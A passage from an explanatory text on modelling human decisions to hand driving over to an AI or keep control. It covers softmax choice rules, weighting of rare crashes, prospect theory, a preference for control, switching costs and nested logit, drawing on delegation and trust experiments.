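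The first choice is the most informative because the learner will also turn against the AI after a few late arrivals. She would need three in a row before she valued it less than her own driving. Researchers could collect many first choices by showing each participant a series of new maps. Because 97 and 27 percent are so far apart, even ten first choices would usually be enough to distinguish the two predictions.

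A learner could pass the test without simulating trips, by having separate values for different kinds of trip. For example, someone who has often seen navigation systems fail near roadworks may distrust the AI whenever a road is closed. The maps should therefore include closures that don't matter, such as one on a road that the AI would never take. A person who simulates the trip will ignore such a closure, unlike someone who reacts to closures in general.

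Another test uses a failure whose cause is gone. If the AI is late because of a crash that has since been cleared, one update lowers the AI's learned value from 0.95 to 0.76 and the learner's probability of choosing it next time from 97 to 89 percent. Someone who imagines the next trip knows that the road is clear, so the delay should not change their probability of choosing the AI.

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025), 16 people drove a simulated car through a town with several construction zones. They could turn the automation on and off as they liked. In the fitted models, trust generally fell and perceived risk rose in the construction zones. The automation never failed, so people cannot have learned this response from its mistakes. They may have looked ahead to the difficult stretch, or brought a general distrust of such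 places from ordinary driving.

Jeevanandam and Jain's model predicts that a person uses the automation when trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough. It matched the driver's actual mode more than 80 percent of the time for 13 of the 16 people, but for three of those 13 it never predicted a switch. They also fitted the model to the first half of the drive for seven people whom it described well. In the second half, its accuracy was above 80 percent for four of them and between 36 and 67 percent for the other three.

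Response times would provide separate evidence of whether people imagine a trip or look up a learned value. Imagining a trip of forty moves should take longer than imagining one of ten, while looking up a learned value should take the same time for both. Researchers would have to let people study the map beforehand, since a longer route also takes longer to read. If people answer faster when one driver has a much higher chance of success, they probably stop simulating once the evidence is strong enough rather than run a fixed number of simulations.

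People may also switch from simulating a trip to choosing by habit as the trip becomes familiar. An experiment that repeated the same commute for several days could detect this. At first, people should take longer to decide about longer trips, and news of a road closure should change their choices at once. If habit takes over, both effects should fade.

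## What the chance of success leaves out

Jane compares only the two drivers' chances of arriving on time. Real people also care how bad a failure would be. They may want to stay in control, dislike changing drivers or prefer to pull over. Modellers can add each of these to the softmax rule, but each is another quantity to measure.

### Rare failures

Suppose one driver has a 0.999 chance of success and the other has a 0.99 chance. The second driver fails ten times as often, but its chance of success is only 0.009 lower. With θ at 8, Jane picks the safer driver only 52 percent of the time. This is reasonable if failure means arriving late, because the safer driver would spare her only nine late arrivals in a thousand trips, but few people would choose almost at random if failure meant a crash.

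Raising θ doesn't help. Jane would need a θ of about 222 to choose the safer driver 88 percent of the time. With that value, she would choose a driver with a 0.5 chance of success over one with a 0.55 chance less than once in 60,000 decisions.

She also has to notice the difference. If she simulates 300 trips with each driver, the safer one has no failures 74 percent of the time and the riskier one 5 percent of the time, so she can usually tell them apart. If she simulates only six trips with each, both drivers have perfect records 94 percent of the time.

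People who learn about risks from their own experience have the same difficulty. In a typical experiment, they click two buttons as often as they like to see what each one pays, and then choose one for real. Other people read the payoffs and probabilities instead. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people. In one experiment they describe, people chose between losing 3 for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled.

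Small samples were the main cause of the gap. People drew a median of 20 times across the two options, and in 36 percent of cases they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. If a driver fails on one trip in a hundred, Jane has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures in eleven trips. But some of the gap remained even when the samples matched the true probabilities.

The finding applies less clearly to handovers, because both drivers are risky options. Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points when one option was safe. When both were risky, the gap almost disappeared on one of their two measures and shrank on the other.

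A terrible outcome might stand out in memory even if it is rare. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested this with 241 people who chose repeatedly between doors on a screen. For one group, one door always took away 4 points, while another took away 40 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The average loss was the same, and people saw what was behind both doors after every choice. In the second half of the experiment, this group still took the risky door 79 percent of the time. Another group chose between a certain 36 points and a 90 percent chance of 40, and took the gamble 91 percent of the time. The rare outcome there, winning nothing, was not extreme. People therefore seem to have given the large loss more weight than the missed win, but still too little.

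A model in which people recall three past outcomes fitted these choices best. A loss that happens one time in ten is absent from three outcomes 73 percent of the time, and a crash that happens one time in a hundred would be absent 97 percent of the time. But losing points in a laboratory is a poor substitute for a crash, so the strength of the effect on the road is unknown.

### Putting a price on harm

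The most direct repair gives each outcome a value. Let an on-time arrival be worth 1, a late one 0 and a crash −H, and let the softmax rule compare the drivers' average values instead of their chances of success. The reward-weighted rule for predicting takeovers does much the same. Suppose the AI arrives on time on 75 percent of trips and crashes on 1 percent, while Jane arrives on time on 50 percent and crashes on 0.1 percent. The AI's lead is then

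0.25 − 0.009H

If Jane ignores crashes, H is zero and she lets the AI drive 88 percent of the time. When H is about 28, she is equally likely to drive or let the AI drive. She lets the AI drive 17 percent of the time when H is 50, and about 0.5 percent of the time when H is 100.

Some evidence suggests that drivers weigh harm. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate, from −10 to 10, how much they would gain or lose by following or ignoring a car's suggestion if the car was right. On average, they rated heeding a collision warning 5.57 and ignoring it −3.96, a difference of 9.53. When the car said there was nothing to avoid, the difference was only 2.52. By these ratings, a driver should heed a warning if the car is right at least 21 percent of the time, but should follow an all-clear only if the car is right at least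 79 percent of the time.

Another 54 people made such decisions in a simulator, with cars whose stated accuracy was 60, 90 or 99 percent. Their choices totaled about 15 percent less than the best the ratings allowed. They were also less likely to avoid a supposed collision when the car was more accurate. A further 54 people, who had very little time to decide, tended to take the safe option whatever the car suggested.

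The ratings are less useful for setting H. The average rating for choosing a longer route against correct advice was −1.92, so ignoring a correct collision warning was rated only about twice as bad. On a scale that ends at −10, raters can hardly express a harm a hundred times as large as a late arrival.

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that people in a simulated level 3 car took over more often on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one. They also trusted the car less on the high-risk drive, so they may have thought a failure was more likely, more harmful or both.

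Choices can reveal H only if the trips involve different kinds of failure. If crashing were the only way to fail, H would multiply the lead just as θ does, and choices couldn't distinguish the two. Researchers would need trips on which the more punctual driver is also the more dangerous one. Simulated estimates are also unreliable when H is large. With H at 100, a single crash in 300 imagined trips lowers a driver's estimated value by a third of an on-time arrival, while a set that happens to include no crashes leaves the danger out of the estimate.

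Drivers might instead set a limit on danger. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) calculate risk by multiplying the perceived probability of an event by its consequences. Their simulated driver aims for a desired speed and corrects only when the risk exceeds a threshold, rather than minimizing risk. The model's speed and position on the road matched the trends in published studies of seven driving situations, although the researchers set its parameters using one volunteer. It covers steering and speed, not handovers. A similar rule for Jane would exclude any driver with more than, say, a 0.5 percent risk of crashing, then compare the remaining drivers' chances of arriving on time. This rule needs no value for H, but it would allow a driver with a 0.49 percent risk and exclude one with a 0.51 percent risk.

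#### Log-odds

Another fix keeps a single kind of failure but replaces each chance S with its log-odds, ln(S/(1 − S)), which enlarges differences between chances near zero or one. With a sensitivity of 1.82, the model still gives 88 percent in the two-route example, where the chances are 0.75 and 0.5, and it predicts that Jane will choose a 0.999 chance over a 0.99 chance 98.5 percent of the time.

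Jane would follow nearly the same rule, with a sensitivity of 2, if she imagined pairs of trips until one driver was two successes ahead. But she would need an average of 218 pairs to choose between drivers with success chances of 0.999 and 0.99, compared with 6.4 in the two-route example. So this rule can describe someone who already knows how often each driver fails, but not someone who has to find out by imagining trips.

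With log-odds, the model also predicts that Jane would choose a driver with a 0.01 chance of success over one with a 0.001 chance 98.5 percent of the time, although both are almost certain to fail. The log-odds are infinite for a driver with no simulated failures, so the model needs a correction, such as adding imaginary successes and failures to the count. The rule still treats a 1 percent risk of arriving late the same as a 1 percent risk of a crash.

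#### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, changes both the values and the probabilities. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they expected to happen. A common version gives a gain x the value x^ρ and a loss of the same size the value −ℓx^ρ. If ρ is below 1, each further unit matters less than the last, and if ℓ is above 1, losses matter more than gains. A probability p then receives the weight

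w(p) = p^η / [p^η + (1 − p)^η]^(1/η)

When η is 0.69, a value researchers often use for losses, a 1 percent risk gets a weight of 4.0 percent and a 0.1 percent risk gets 0.84 percent. The difference between them grows from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, estimated ρ and ℓ from people's choices between gambles, using a softmax rule for the final choice. The medians were 0.65 for ρ and 1.51 for ℓ. With these medians, a crash has a value of about −30 if it is a loss of 100 and every other outcome counts as zero. The weighted difference between the drivers is then 0.94, and with θ at 8, Jane picks the safer driver more than 99.9 percent of the time. Setting H at 100 gives almost the same result, because the larger weights on rare events make up for the smaller value of the loss.

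The two approaches differ when Jane learns from experience. If she gave both risks half their true probability, the difference would fall to 0.14 and she would pick the safer driver 75 percent of the time. The model therefore has to include how she learned about each driver, since she may have read the AI's safety record but know her own driving only from experience. Giving rare failures less weight could also count the same effect twice, because a small number of simulated trips already tends to leave them out.

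Prospect theory adds three quantities to θ, as well as a reference point that researchers have to guess. If Jane expects to be on time, arriving late is a loss. If she already expects to be late, arriving late is neither a loss nor a gain, and arriving on time is a gain.

### Wanting to stay in control

Some people would rather rely on themselves even if they expect to do worse. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants estimated the chances that they and a partner would each answer a quiz question correctly, then bet on one of the two answers. To maximize their expected earnings given these estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of the expected earnings.

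Because the researchers used people's own estimates, overconfidence can't explain this result. In a working-paper version with the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) attributed about two thirds of people's excess bets on themselves to overconfidence and one third to a preference for control. The most common premium for control was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

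The partner in that study was a person. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a larger premium with algorithms. Fifty people chose between pairs of shapes, one of which would win £10. The winning shape was random, so their own chance was always 50 percent. After seeing an algorithm's success rate and fee, they could pay it to choose for them. Delegating was the better choice on half the trials, but people delegated on only 29 percent.

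People delegated half the time when the algorithm was worth £8.15 on average, although their own choice was worth only £5. Part of this gap came from their belief that they could pick the right shape 57 percent of the time. Even allowing for that, they gave up £2.50 to choose for themselves, or £3.53 when the task was to avoid losing £10. They also judged fairly accurately how often they had delegated well, so many probably knew that choosing for themselves was costing them money. The experiment can't rule out that some people may have been avoiding a fee rather than a loss of control.

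To include such a preference in the softmax rule, subtract a constant, φ:

π(AI) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θΔ − φ))]

Jane is now equally likely to choose either driver when Δ is φ/θ instead of zero. If the prize is £10, £2.50 is worth 25 percentage points of success probability, so φ would be 2 when θ is 8. In the working paper, the premium was between $0.62 and $1.19 on a prize of $20, or 3 to 6 percentage points. The table gives the probability that Jane lets the AI drive.

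| AI's lead | No premium | 5-point premium (φ = 0.4) | 25-point premium (φ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.125 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The smaller premium hardly changes the predictions for clear cases, but the larger one cancels the AI's lead in the two-route example, making either choice about equally likely. The experiments therefore support including the constant but give little indication of how large it would be in a car.

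#### Evidence from recent AI systems

Recent delegation studies also find that people want control, though they don't always want to do the work themselves. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three, each using three kinds of AI help in turn. Forty-four percent preferred an AI that suggested moves, and only 19 percent preferred one that acted for them. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only with the AI that acted for people, because people often changed or ignored good suggestions.

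*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, found that people would let an AI do large parts of a task if they kept oversight or the final say. In the simulated commutes, Jane can't switch back after accepting the AI's offer, so she gives up authority as well as the work of driving. A driver who can take the wheel back at any time keeps that authority and may need a much smaller premium, φ.

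Other studies suggest the opposite. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's suggested answers adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they did no worse than people without its help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from a correct AI answer, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The rate at which wrong advice misled them rose above 10 percent when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

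Drivers also often leave the car in control for too long. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people drove repeatedly with a system that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. Eighty-six percent intervened only after the car had passed a speed-limit sign too fast, and two people hit an obstacle. In *Do you trust me?*, a road study in which a hidden experimenter did the "automated" steering, most drivers had spent only a couple of hours with the car but did not intervene during a sudden evasive manoeuvre. People in both studies may have noticed the problem late or had too little time to act, so neither result shows that they preferred to give up control.

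The value of φ therefore has to vary between people and situations, and it can be negative. For example, someone may let an AI drive even though it drives worse than they do, so they can read or feel less responsible for what happens. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that using AI lowers people's sense of responsibility for the consequences.

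A constant that researchers fit only to choices will also include the effects of overconfidence, distrust and the pleasure of driving. To isolate the preference for control, they need people's own estimates of both chances of success. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports such estimates from 240 people, who made 7,200 decisions about whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer. In the paper's logistic rule, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence. Jane's rule requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and random variation could easily explain the difference.

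Both coefficients are much smaller than the θ of 8 that Tsirtsis and colleagues chose. They are close to the apparent θ of 2 for someone who imagines each option just once, but imprecision in people's reports also makes such coefficients smaller. The coefficients do not identify φ, because the fitted rule has a separate constant for each task, and that constant also includes how attractive the task was to delegate.

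### The cost of changing driver

Changing driver takes effort. Jane has to put down her phone, look at the road and find the pedals. She may also expect to regret a bad result more if she caused it by switching than if she left things as they were. A penalty ψ for changing driver adds ψ to θΔ if the AI is already driving and subtracts it if Jane is:

- AI driving: π(AI) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θΔ − φ + ψ))]
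- Jane driving: π(AI) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θΔ − φ − ψ))]

Default odds in Ortega and Braun's formula have the same effect, and odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a ψ of 2.2. If ψ is 0.8 and Jane has no preference for control, she needs a lead of 0.1 before she is as likely to switch as to stay. With route B closed, her lead over the AI is 0.125. She then leaves the AI in control 45 percent of the time if it is already driving, but hands over to it only 14 percent of the time if she is driving. Without the penalty, she would choose the AI 27 percent of the time in either case.

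A commute with a single request isn't enough to measure this penalty. If the AI is driving whenever it asks, φ and ψ appear only as the difference ψ − φ, so a driver with no preference for control and no switching cost makes the same choices as one with a strong preference and an equally large cost. Varying who drives first, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did in their videos, would help if participants made the decisions themselves. But who is driving also affects what Jane knows, since she learns about the traffic from the AI's turns. The task also ends after one answer, so it can't show whether she would keep changing her mind.

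Suppose the AI asks Jane every minute for half an hour, and both drivers are equally good. Without a penalty, she would change driver about 15 times. With a penalty ψ of 2.2, she would do so about three times. If the AI's lead slowly rose and fell, the penalty would also make her hand over control at a lead 2ψ/θ higher than the one at which she took it back. The threshold in Gao and Lee's model produces the same kind of gap.

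Slow learning can look like a switching cost. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs about the AI by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Suppose Jane reacts the same way to news of the closure. The AI's true chance of success drops from 0.75 to 0.375, but she lowers her estimate only to 0.56. If the AI is driving, she leaves it in control 62 percent of the time, as she would with accurate beliefs and a ψ of 1.5.

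To tell the two apart, researchers could give her the same news while she is driving. If she is slow to change her beliefs, she will still choose the AI 62 percent of the time, because she still thinks it is slightly better. If her beliefs are accurate and ψ is 1.5, she will choose the AI only 8 percent of the time.

Allowing repeated switches would make the simulation harder, because a person who looks ahead would consider whether handing over to the AI was worth the effort if she would soon want to drive again.

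### A third option

Softmax can predict choices badly when two options are almost the same. Suppose Jane and the AI drive equally well, so softmax predicts that she will choose each half the time. The manufacturer then adds a second AI mode that drives identically but has a different name. Softmax now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so Jane's predicted share of the driving falls from 50 to 33 percent, although she has no new reason to trust the AI.

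Economists call this the red bus, blue bus problem. If a commuter is indifferent between a car and a blue bus, painting half the buses red should not make them take the bus two thirds of the time. The error follows from Luce's axiom, which requires the odds between Jane and the first AI mode to stay even when the second is added. Equivalently, softmax adds independent noise to each mode, so the AI has two chances to look unusually good. With θ at 8, this has the same effect on the predicted choice as adding 8.7 percentage points to the AI's chance of success.

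The *nested logit* model groups similar options, here the two AI modes. It chooses within the group by softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(θSᵢ/δ), and gives the whole group the value

V = (δ/θ) · ln[Σᵢ exp(θSᵢ/δ)]

A second softmax choice, with sensitivity θ, then compares V with Jane's own chance. The number δ, between 0 and 1, describes how different the grouped options are. When δ is 1, the model is ordinary softmax, and as δ approaches 0, identical options count as one. For two identical modes, V is S + δ · ln(2)/θ, so a δ of 0.2 reduces the unwarranted bonus from 8.7 to 1.7 percentage points.

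| Options and rule | Jane drives, equal chances | Jane drives, AI leads by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI mode | 50% | 12% |
| Two identical modes, softmax | 33% | 6% |
| Two identical modes, nested logit, δ = 0.2 | 47% | 11% |

The modeller must decide which options belong together and estimate δ from choices made with and without the extra mode. Trips on which every option has the same chance of success are best for this, since about a hundred decisions would usually be enough to tell 33 percent from 47 percent. Nested logit also can't correct an earlier error in the simulated chances. If Jane imagined a few trips separately for each mode, the AI would again have two opportunities to look better than it is by luck, unless she realised that the modes were the same and reused her imagined trips.

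Pulling over guarantees that Jane will be late, so softmax gives it a probability of only 0.2 percent in the two-route example with both routes open. The probability rises to 31 percent if the AI's chance of arriving on time is 0.02 and Jane's is 0.01, because no option is then likely to get her there on time. Neither figure accounts for danger, which affects the prediction once the model includes a value for harm. Suppose that in thick fog the AI would crash on 2 percent of trips and Jane on 1 percent, while their chances of arriving on time are still 0.75 and 0.5. If stopping is safe and H is 100, softmax predicts that Jane will pull over 98 percent of the time.

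Even with the right values, softmax may mispredict which choices people abandon to pull over. Suppose 60 of 100 people let the AI drive and 40 drive themselves. When pulling over becomes an option, 20 people choose it. Under softmax, the first two groups must shrink in proportion, to 48 and 32. But the people who pull over may be mostly those who distrust the AI and are too tired to drive, which might leave 58 and 22. Nested logit can reproduce these numbers by grouping driving and pulling over as two ways of not relying on the AI, with δ at about 0.13.
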